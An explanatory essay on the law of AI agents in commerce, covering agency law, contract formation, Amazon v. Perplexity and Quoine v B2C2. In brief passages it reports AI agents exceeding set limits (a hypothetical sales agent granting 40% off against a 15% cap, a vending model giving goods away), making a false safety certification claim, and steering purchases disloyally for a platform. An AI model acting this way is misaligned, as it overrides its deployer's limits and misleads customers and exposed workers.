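# When autonomous AI agents bind, expose or establish the businesses that deploy them

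## The parties, the legal consequences and one example company

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and uses other programs to carry out tasks in several steps, without a person approving each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls ordinary language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and AI agents "autopilots", which take actions toward a goal. A program that drafts an e-mail for a salesperson to check is a copilot. A program that reads a customer's message, looks up the stock, offers a price and books the order is an AI agent.

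Businesses now use AI agents to negotiate, sell, buy and answer customers, jobs in which an employee could legally commit the firm. When an AI agent makes a mistake or sells well in a distant market, someone has to work out what the business owes and to whom. Judges, legislators and treaty negotiators wrote the relevant rules with human representatives in mind, and those rules do not always fit software.

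### What AI agents do in commerce

CarMax, the largest used-car retailer in the United States, now uses AI voice agents built with the software company Sierra to answer every call to its stores and customer centres, according to PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026). The agents mostly answer questions, such as when a store is open or whether a car is still on the lot, and pass other calls to employees. CarMax (2026) reports that the agents started in May and that the rate of unresolved calls has fallen since then. The company is extending the agents to book appraisals and test drives, but employees still close the sale.

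Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further in an experiment with its own staff, described in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. For a week, AI agents then posted the goods, negotiated and closed deals on the employees' behalf without asking them to approve anything. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards met and swapped the goods. The market was friendly, made up of volunteers with $100 each from the company to spend, so it is a poor guide to how the same software would fare against a buyer trying to exploit it. In parallel runs, some employees were represented by a weaker Claude model, which sold for less and paid more, yet they rated their deals just as fair as the others did, which suggests that a firm whose AI agent bargains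 badly may not notice.

Customers have AI agents too. Forter, a company that screens online payments for fraud, counted 197 times as many orders by shoppers' AI agents between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). In the week of 23 November, four-fifths of the agents' orders went through a store's ordinary web pages, where the agent browses, fills in the forms and pays much as a shopper would. Other agents use the telephone. Grok Bot can ring a business and negotiate a bill for a subscriber, who is legally responsible for the call (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026).

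The multiple of 197 mostly reflects how few such orders there were a year earlier. Target's chief executive told analysts in November that AI agents were behind only a small amount of the retailer's sales, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Wahba also describes a test in which Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. For sellers, the best official US figure covers AI of every kind. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on Census Bureau survey data, 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year, and 52% of those used it in sales and marketing. That is about 9% of all firms, and the share with an AI agent that can close a sale must be smaller.

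### Who stands around an AI agent

The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent software and supplies it to others. The deployer is the business that uses the AI agent in its own dealings. The third party is the customer, supplier or stranger on the other side of the dealing. In the car example, Sierra is a developer, CarMax is the deployer and the caller is the third party.

Real supply chains are often longer. The European Union's AI Act divides the developer's role between the provider of the model and the provider of the system built around it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen the gaps in what these companies and the deployer know about each other's part. A deployer usually cannot look inside the model, and the model's developer may not know what discounts the deployer allows.

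"User" can mean different people. In much of the legal writing, the user is the person who gives the AI agent its goal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), for example, describes someone who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora and gets it fully booked and paid for. When a business puts an AI agent in a chat window on its website, however, the user is the customer, a third party whose interests are opposed to the deployer's at least on price. If the customer sends its own AI agent, there may be no human in the conversation.

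### Contract, wrong and presence

Three things can happen to a business through its AI agent, and people often run them together.

A contract may bind the business, which must then perform it or pay damages. If a business's AI agent sells a machine too cheaply to the shop next door, the business may have to deliver it at that price, but it has wronged nobody and has not acquired a presence anywhere new.

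The firm may be liable for a wrong, which means it must pay for harm whether or not it had a contract with the person harmed. For example, if its AI agent posts a false statement that a local rival's machines catch fire, the rival can sue, even though it never bought anything from the firm and the dispute is confined to one town.

Or the business may be present in a place, meaning a state or country can tax it or a court there can hear a claim against it. If the firm opens a staffed showroom in another state, it may have tax duties there before it has taken an order or hurt anyone.

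Software makes it easy for a business to acquire a legal presence in a place without having premises there. Most US states require an out-of-state business to collect their sales tax once its sales into the state pass a threshold, often around $100,000 a year or 200 transactions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026). Only total sales count, so the requirement can apply even if every sale was correctly priced and every customer was satisfied. An AI agent that answers customers at all hours may take the business past the threshold without anyone at head office having decided to enter that market. The test for presence also varies by area of law. Tax treaties use the idea of a permanent establishment, US state taxes use nexus (a sufficient connection with the state), and courts ask whether they have personal jurisdiction,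 which is power over the particular defendant.

Contract and wrong are hardest to tell apart when the software misstates a price. Desai and Riedl describe Air Canada's customer service chatbot as having promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, which sounds like a matter of contract. In the BBC's headline on the same case, the airline was liable for its chatbot's "bad advice", which sounds like a wrong. The difference affects what a customer must prove and how much they can recover. Desai and Riedl also mention a company whose owner used AI tools for customer service and honoured the incorrect prices that customers had received. That was sensible business, but it is not evidence of a legal duty, since a firm may keep a bargain to protect its reputation even if no court would have enforced it.

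### The legal vocabulary

Agency law is the body of rules about acting through someone else. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, under that other's control, with power to change the other's legal position. The principal is the person for whom the legal agent acts. A salesperson at a car dealership is a legal agent and the dealership is the principal: when the salesperson signs the order, the dealership owes the car. (The similarity of "legal agent" and "AI agent" is an accident of computer science's vocabulary, and it settles nothing about the law.)

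Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. If the dealership tells the salesperson to take no more than 5% off, a deal at 10% off is outside the salesperson's actual authority, whatever the customer believed. The customer's belief can matter under a separate doctrine, apparent authority, which protects a third party who reasonably relied on something the principal said or did.

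Attribution means treating an act as a particular person's act, although a legal agent or a machine carried it out. It comes before deciding whether the act was lawful or binding.

In law, a tool is a thing whose effects count as the acts of the person using it. When a vending machine drops a can, for example, its owner has sold the can, and the question of the machine's authority does not arise.

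The law attributes sales made by a salesperson or through a vending machine to the business, but on different grounds, so the results can differ when something goes wrong. A private limit on discounts restricts a salesperson's authority, whereas in a tool the same limit is only a setting, and the owner may be left with the result if that setting fails. Scholars disagree over whether an AI agent is more like the salesperson or the tool.

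The usual starting point in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Its definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires "one person" to agree that "another person" will represent them and take their direction, and the second person to consent. In law, "person" includes companies as well as human beings, but not software. It is also unclear what would count as consent from a program, which does what its instructions and training lead it to do and has no bargaining position of its own.

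The same difficulty arises outside agency law. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable, without any fault of its own, for a wrong that another *person* committed. Many tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company when a *person* there regularly concludes the company's contracts. Read literally, these rules no longer cover a business that replaces its salespeople with software, although its customers may see no change. But some other rules don't depend on a representative. A sales threshold is measured in dollars, and a claim for careless design depends on the deployer's or developer's own conduct. When someone must bear a duty, the law can also place it directly on the business. Aleksandra Bal, a tax specialist at the payments company Stripe, takes that view of sales tax and European value-added tax in the Bloomberg Government article. Bal reasons that AI systems have no legal personality,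 so the liability must attach to a legal entity, which in practice may be the company that operates the AI agent.

### The example company

The example company is an Ohio firm that sells handheld scanners to warehouses at a list price of $500. All its staff work in Ohio. It has put an AI agent on its website, which makes it the deployer. The agent answers enquiries, bargains over price, accepts orders without staff review and gives after-sale help by chat. The agent's model runs on rented cloud servers in Frankfurt.

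The company has instructed the AI agent to offer no more than 15% off, and customers cannot see this instruction. Yearly sales come to $3 million in Germany and $600,000 in California. That would be 6,000 and 1,200 scanners at list price, and more at a discount.

This is a bolder arrangement than CarMax's, where an employee still closes the sale. It is closer to Anthropic's staff market, which had no human sign-off, though Anthropic noted that this did not reflect how it thinks AI agents should work in the real world. The company deploying this agent probably chose this arrangement because a $500 scanner is a standard product that buyers don't need to try first, and because reviewing every small order would cost more than it saved.

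Two things then go wrong.

A buyer in California wants 200 scanners and bargains hard in the chat. The AI agent agrees to 40% off and confirms the order.

| 200 scanners | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $500 | $100,000 |
| 15% off, the most the instruction allows | $425 | $85,000 |
| 40% off, as agreed | $300 | $60,000 |

The company is $25,000 worse off than at its own limit, on an order equal to a tenth of a year's California sales.

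Mishaps of this kind have already happened on a small scale. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic had a Claude model run an office vending machine in 2025. The model sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Those were 2025 models, and the people haggling with them were partly playing. Newer models are more capable, but Visa's test suggests that in autumn 2026 AI agents still often misunderstood what their users wanted.

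The other mishap concerns safety, not price. A customer asks in the chat whether the scanner is safe to use in a room where workers handle solvents, and the AI agent replies that it is certified for use near flammable vapour. The scanner has no such certificate. Ordinary electronics can ignite this vapour, so manufacturers put equipment for these rooms through separate testing. The reply costs the company nothing that day, but the later cost depends on who acts on it. The person hurt could be a warehouse worker who never bought anything from the company or saw the chat.

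## Is an AI agent an agent in law, or a tool?

Deborah DeMott concludes in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is not a legal agent. The American Law Institute appointed her as the sole reporter, or drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, its summary of agency law. The contract-law scholar Eliza Mik agrees with most of the article in her review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026).

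### DeMott's argument

DeMott starts from the definition of legal agency, which requires consent on both sides. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". A new shop assistant who turns up and starts serving has consented without signing anything, because they could have stayed at home. A program makes no such choice, since it starts when someone runs it.

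A legal agent also owes its principal loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The buyer may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. Software cannot keep the $1,000 for itself, but the company that supplies the software could.

A legal agent may also be liable to the principal for losses. If a principal allows $100 for a courier and the legal agent spends $150, the legal agent may owe the other $50. Mik adds that a legal agent must therefore have assets of its own. That step is weaker than the rest, since an employee with no savings is still a legal agent. A sounder argument is that the principal can sue an employee but not a program.

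Control is the only element of legal agency that software can satisfy, at least roughly, because a deployer writes the instructions and can switch the program off. But a driver also controls a car, so control alone cannot distinguish a legal agent from a tool.

An agency relationship requires two persons. The Restatement, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations, which excludes animals and objects. According to a comment on the definition, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott likewise describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and writes that it is the legal agent of neither.

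Powell builds on the comment's qualifier, "at present". The drafters in 2006 had in mind programs that follow fixed rules in predictable settings, whereas newer systems can plan and cope with events that nobody anticipated. Powell therefore thinks the law should treat the newer systems as persons. DeMott has now considered such systems and finds their autonomy legally irrelevant. Her argument is stronger because none of its premises concerns intelligence. The law treats a shell company with no staff as a person because a statute makes it one, but it does not treat a dog as a person, even though a dog has wants and makes choices.

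### Agency law as a guide

Many scholars borrow from agency law without claiming that an AI agent is a legal agent. They are interested in the problems of getting someone else to do a job, which courts have dealt with for centuries.

Kolt combines the case law with the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when one party relies on another to act for it. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user will not see most of what the AI agent does. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or when the AI agent should ask for consent. The AI agent may serve somebody else's interests, and it may pass part of the work to other AI agents that the user did not choose.

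Employers handle these problems in a human workforce with pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no workforce has reached. Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to let people see what AI agents are doing, settle who is liable for harm, and make the agents take account of people other than their users.

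Desai and Riedl have more faith in existing engineering. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which in engineering is a statement of what a program has to do. The threat of damages or prosecution deters a human representative but not software, so they would have engineers prevent the same harms by design. They think that access controls in online commerce and the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests already do much of this.

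Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl want them to add loyalty. In their earlier paper, a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450, because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase could pass as helpful, honest and harmless, since the user got the item within budget, but a person who did the same when buying for someone else would have broken the duty of loyalty. In that paper, they also call for disclosure, so that a seller knows whom an AI agent represents. They also want the agent to explain itself before it acts, so that the user can stop it.

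When an AI agent belongs to the seller, it is fair to ask to whom it owes loyalty. The scanner company's agent chats with customers but works for the company, as a salesperson would. Riedl and Desai accept this difference, allowing that an assistant that represents a shop may decline to discuss a competitor's product.

The scanner company's two mishaps also illustrate the limits of engineering. A software check that rejected any order below $425 a unit would have stopped the 40% discount but not the false safety claim, which never passed through the ordering system. Riedl and Desai themselves note that such controls help less when an AI agent can make promises or negotiate before the order goes through. Kolt's pessimism therefore looks closer to the truth for harm done in conversation.

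DeMott warns that selective borrowing from agency law may separate its terms from the rules that give them meaning. The warning has little force against Kolt or against Desai and Riedl, who draw on the problems agency law addresses without proposing that AI systems be legal agents. It has more force against an earlier article in Communications of the ACM, which denied that a program is a thing or a tool and proposed granting sophisticated programs the status of legal agents. The article argued that this was needed to adequately protect both the people who use programs and the people who deal with them. Mik's answer, which she gives when discussing DeMott's suggestion that customers might still rely on apparent authority, is that if the software is a tool, its user is liable without recourse to agency law.

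### Legal personhood

Some writers would remove the obstacle by making the software a legal person. Powell prefers to grant personhood directly, on the moral ground that autonomy deserves recognition. Powell's fallback is a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which someone sets up a limited liability company, leaves it without members and puts the software in control. The company is already a legal person, so the software acts through it. Powell concedes that any state legislature could close this route by amending its statute.

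The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), replies that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has long recognised nonhuman persons, and Rajagopalan's examples run from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) through Hindu idols and waqfs (Islamic endowments) to rivers. In each case human officeholders acted for the nonhuman person, and the law could find, question, prosecute and replace them. AI agents reverse this arrangement, since they act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who bears responsibility. Rajagopalan therefore sets legal status aside and asks whom the law can reach.

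Legal personhood for the AI agent would do little for a warehouse worker injured because of the scanner company's false safety claim. An agent with no assets could not pay damages, and the worker already has a company in Ohio to sue. Rajagopalan's concern applies more to an AI agent that nobody admits to running.

### Imputed knowledge

Making an AI agent a legal agent would also change what knowledge courts attribute to a business. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, a court treats a principal as knowing the facts that its legal agent knows, if those facts are material to the legal agent's duties. If a mechanic at a car dealership notices that a car's brakes are failing, the dealership cannot defend itself by showing that the mechanic never told the manager.

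Suppose a customer tells the scanner company's AI agent that a battery overheated and scorched a shelf. The agent apologises and arranges a refund, and no employee reads the exchange. If the AI agent were a legal agent, the company would be treated as knowing about the battery from that moment, and the next person burned by one of these batteries could argue that the company kept selling a product it knew was dangerous. A company whose AI agent handles thousands of conversations would be treated as knowing a great deal, perhaps including inferences that no human had drawn.

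DeMott lists imputed knowledge among the awkward consequences of treating AI agents as legal agents, but she also sees an advantage in it. Outsiders usually find it hard to prove what a company knew. She suggests that imputing an AI agent's knowledge to the company could simplify litigation and reduce the legal effects of AI systems' opacity.

Mik objects that the rule was made for knowledge in human brains. Whatever a neural network "knows" is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, and is difficult to extract. It is also debatable whether software knows anything. The objection is strong for what a model absorbed in training, but weaker for the battery complaint, which the company probably has as ordinary text in a searchable chat log. The court could ask whether a company that invites complaints through a chat window ought to read them, without deciding what the AI agent knew.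 The same question arises if the AI agent is a tool.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, treated AI agents as tools in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It was the first such court to consider AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

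Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions about where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

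Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string (the label a browser uses to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist demand, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, and sued in November 2025 under the federal act and its Californian counterpart.

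In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the court decides the case. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that she based it on the use of customers' password-protected accounts by Perplexity's shopping assistant. The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

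A panel of three judges set the injunction aside on 4 August. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The judges held that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's.

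The panel concluded that *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) did not decide this case. There the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook's site, but the judges assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission. The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have made it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an AI-assisted browser.

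The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They confined the holding to "access" under the act, on the facts before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity could escape tort liability for what the assistant does. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

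On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). A software trade association supported the request, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its AI agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September, the court denied the request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon can still pursue the case in the district court, where the panel had sent it back.

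Calling the assistant a tool settled only that the assistant was not the one who accessed Amazon. The choice between Perplexity and the user depended on which machine sent the requests. If Perplexity's servers had browsed Amazon, the assistant would still have been a tool, but Perplexity might have been the one accessing the site. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what software providers do for their users, and to treat a provider as the legal actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. He also asks what the ruling means for users, since it treats them as the ones accessing Amazon.

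### The scanner company with a tool

The scanner company's AI agent is the company's tool, even though the customer types into the chat much as a Comet user types a request. The company chose the software, wrote its instructions, pays for the servers in Frankfurt and takes the money from the sales. It is therefore the user in the Restatement's sense, and the customer is the third party. The reasoning that helped Perplexity works against a deployer like the scanner company, which uses the tool for its own business rather than supplying it to someone else.

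The company cannot argue that a representative exceeded its authority by ordering the 200 scanners, because it had no representative. It also cannot recover the $25,000 overspend from the AI agent, as a principal sometimes can from a human legal agent. Whether the order is a binding contract at $300 a scanner depends instead on the rules about how contracts form.

The false safety claim is harder because no other person committed the wrong, so vicarious liability is unavailable. The injured worker has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example by deploying the AI agent without testing what it told customers about safety, or else claim against the developer.

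Treating the AI agent as a tool determines whose act it was, but not what that person knew or intended. In Amazon's case, the act matched the intent, because Comet's users wanted to shop on Amazon and did. At the scanner company, the people who know that the scanner has no certificate never claimed that it had one, and the software that generated the claim has no knowledge in the legal sense.

*Acting with AI* (2026) describes this problem in general terms, as harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The paper calls this "autonomous drift". It distinguishes drift from pure tool use, which it leaves to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings, and from cases in which a person and an AI system plan together. The safety claim looks like drift, since nobody at the company asked for it or worked it out with the AI agent.

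One answer is for courts to infer or impute intent where no human had any. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that takes this approach to the "phantom agent". A developer, deployer or user could then not escape liability by saying that the machine acted on its own. But a company that was merely careless might be held liable for deceit.

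The missing intent matters little to the injured worker, because suing for negligence does not require proof of intent. It matters more to a customer who bought scanners for a solvent room and wants to sue for fraud. That customer would normally have to prove that whoever made the claim about the scanners knew it was false or did not care whether it was true.

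## Contracts formed by software

If the scanner company's AI agent is a tool, then the company itself sold 200 scanners at 40% off, even though nobody there read the buyer's messages or the agent's reply. Courts seldom require a meeting of minds, although people often describe a contract as one.

### The objective test of agreement

A court decides whether two parties agreed by asking what a reasonable person in each party's place would have understood from the other's words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farm owner wrote an agreement to sell the farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, then claimed that it had been a joke over drinks. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken the offer seriously.

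The test also applies to machines. In the English case of *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The owner does not need to know that the customer exists.

The car park's owner had fixed the price in advance, whereas the scanner company's AI agent arrived at $300 during the chat. This makes little difference from the buyer's side. The buyer asked the seller's website for a price and received a confirmed order, which a reasonable person would call a deal.

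The test protects only a reasonable reader, though, so a buyer who knows that the seller's words are a mistake cannot hold the seller to them. Most disputes about software contracts are therefore about mistake rather than whether a machine can agree to anything.

### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies between parties who have agreed, expressly or by their conduct, to deal electronically. It is meant to remove obstacles to electronic dealing while leaving the rest of contract law unchanged.

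Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated system that starts actions or answers electronic messages on its own, without human review. The drafters' comment describes a machine with "a tool function", although the name suggests legal agency. The drafters explain that the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own.

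Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. In one of the drafters' examples, a firm's computer sends a purchase order in the firm's name when stock runs low, and both the order and the signature on it are attributed to the firm.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the same wording, as most enactments do. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that a contract fails because no human intended it, and they explain in their comment that the intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Ordinary contract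 law then determines the terms.

Section 10 covers errors. If a warehouse manager types 1,000 instead of 100 into an order form, and the seller's software offers no chance to correct it, the manager may escape the order by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused. The drafters hoped this would push sellers to add confirmation screens. Only a human being who makes an error has this right. The drafters leave errors made by software to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a checking procedure that would have caught them.

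Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not explain when an action is attributable, so a court must look elsewhere, usually to section 9 or the common law.

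### Do the definitions fit an AI agent?

The wording of the 1999 definition easily covers an AI agent, because an AI agent initiates actions and responds to messages without human review. The doubt arises because the drafters assumed a program that acts only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", such as a computer that orders more brake pads when the shelf is empty. Someone chose that rule, so it is natural to find the firm's intention in it, but nobody at the scanner company chose the $300 figure.

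The drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote in their comment that, if such programs emerged, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly". They thus invited courts to stretch the definition, but gave no guidance on whether attribution should become harder when the program composes its own terms.

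*Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asks whether it goes too far to attribute intention to a human user when software applies its own "judgement" to the terms. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot supply the objectively manifested intent that a contractual promise needs.

Scholz relies on the wrong evidence. The objective test depends on what the other party could see, and customers never see the software's instructions. A company that tells its software "use your discretion on price" and then puts it in a sales window appears to customers to be ready to bargain. The second half of the drafters' phrase, the *use* of the machine, still supplies the company's intention to be bound by whatever bargains the software struck. If the company would have disliked a particular bargain, that is a reason to ask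 whether the doctrine of mistake applies.

The condition in E-SIGN is a problem only for a court that refuses to treat an AI agent as a tool. Such a court would need another basis for attributing the AI agent's actions to the business that deployed it, and it could not rely on agency law because, as DeMott showed, an AI agent is not a legal agent. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet as a tool suggests that courts may avoid this problem, though that description concerned only an anti-hacking statute.

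### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for countries to enact. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an explanatory guide. Unlike the American drafters, the commission wrote for AI from the start. The law defines an "automated system" to include software that operates in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

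Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under the guide, judges should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, and the suggested factors include who deployed the system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits. These factors all point to the scanner company rather than the firm that owns the servers in Frankfurt. Under Article 7, deployers also cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

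Under article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action if both the user of the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had they known of it. Some of those who prepared the text thought that existing law already dealt with unexpected actions and that a separate rule might interfere with it, so article 8 is optional for countries that enact the rest. The commission also considered a rule on how to establish what a party using software knew or intended, but left that to judges.

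No country appears to have adopted the Model Law, though the latest model law tracked in UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of 1 September dates from 2022, so the overview may have missed an enactment. By comparison, more than 90 countries have enacted the commission's 1996 law on electronic commerce. In a May 2026 note, the UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) called the uptake of the commission's electronic commerce texts "uneven" and outlined a plan to merge them, including the rules on automated contracting, into one. Commonwealth countries could instead enact the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025), a single bill that also covers automated contracting, as the Cambridge International Law Journal notes.

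### Europe and the United Kingdom

In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and scholars, adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. These rules would not help the scanner company, whose customers are businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), from a separate institute project, contains draft clauses that companies could put into their own agreements. The institute has not yet approved the draft, which is dated 28 May. Neither text is legislation, but the clauses can bind companies that agree to them.

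The United Kingdom has no general statute on contracts formed by AI agents, so English courts would apply the objective test and cases such as *Thornton*. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that existing law could accommodate "smart legal contracts", in which a computer program performs some or all of the terms. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, it raised questions about autonomous systems but proposed no reforms. On mistake, English courts can look to *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). A seller of hare skins quoted its price per skin as a price per pound, which cut the price to about a third of what it intended. The court refused to enforce the sale because the buyer must have realised the mistake.

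### Quoine v B2C2

That buyer was a person who read the offer. When software reads the offer, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it so that customers would always have someone to deal with. Its program copied prices from other exchanges and did about 98% of this market-making. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. This cut the program off from outside prices, and the exchange's list of offers thinned out.

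Two customers were trading with ether, a cryptocurrency, they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions against the depleted list, calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran without supervision. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so the software could keep running when it found too few offers to work from.

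On 19 April the two customers' accounts bought about 309 ether in 13 trades, at roughly 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a completed trade as irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the two customers' purchases were void or voidable for mistake.

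Singapore's law on this came from an earlier case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), in which a website mistakenly offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, can also undo a contract if the other party ought to have known and took unfair advantage.

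Four of the five judges, among them the Chief Justice of Singapore and a former Chief Justice of Australia, ruled for B2C2 (Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) lists the majority). They held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Because B2C2's software was deterministic and did what Boonen had programmed it to do, they looked to his state of mind to decide what B2C2 knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, they asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and had acted to exploit that. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. The majority also considered what he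 knew up to the moment of each contract, but reached the same result, since he had set the price to keep his program running and did not know of the trades until later.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader, aware of the circumstances of the trades, would have concluded. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not keep the gain merely because its computers were trading unsupervised.

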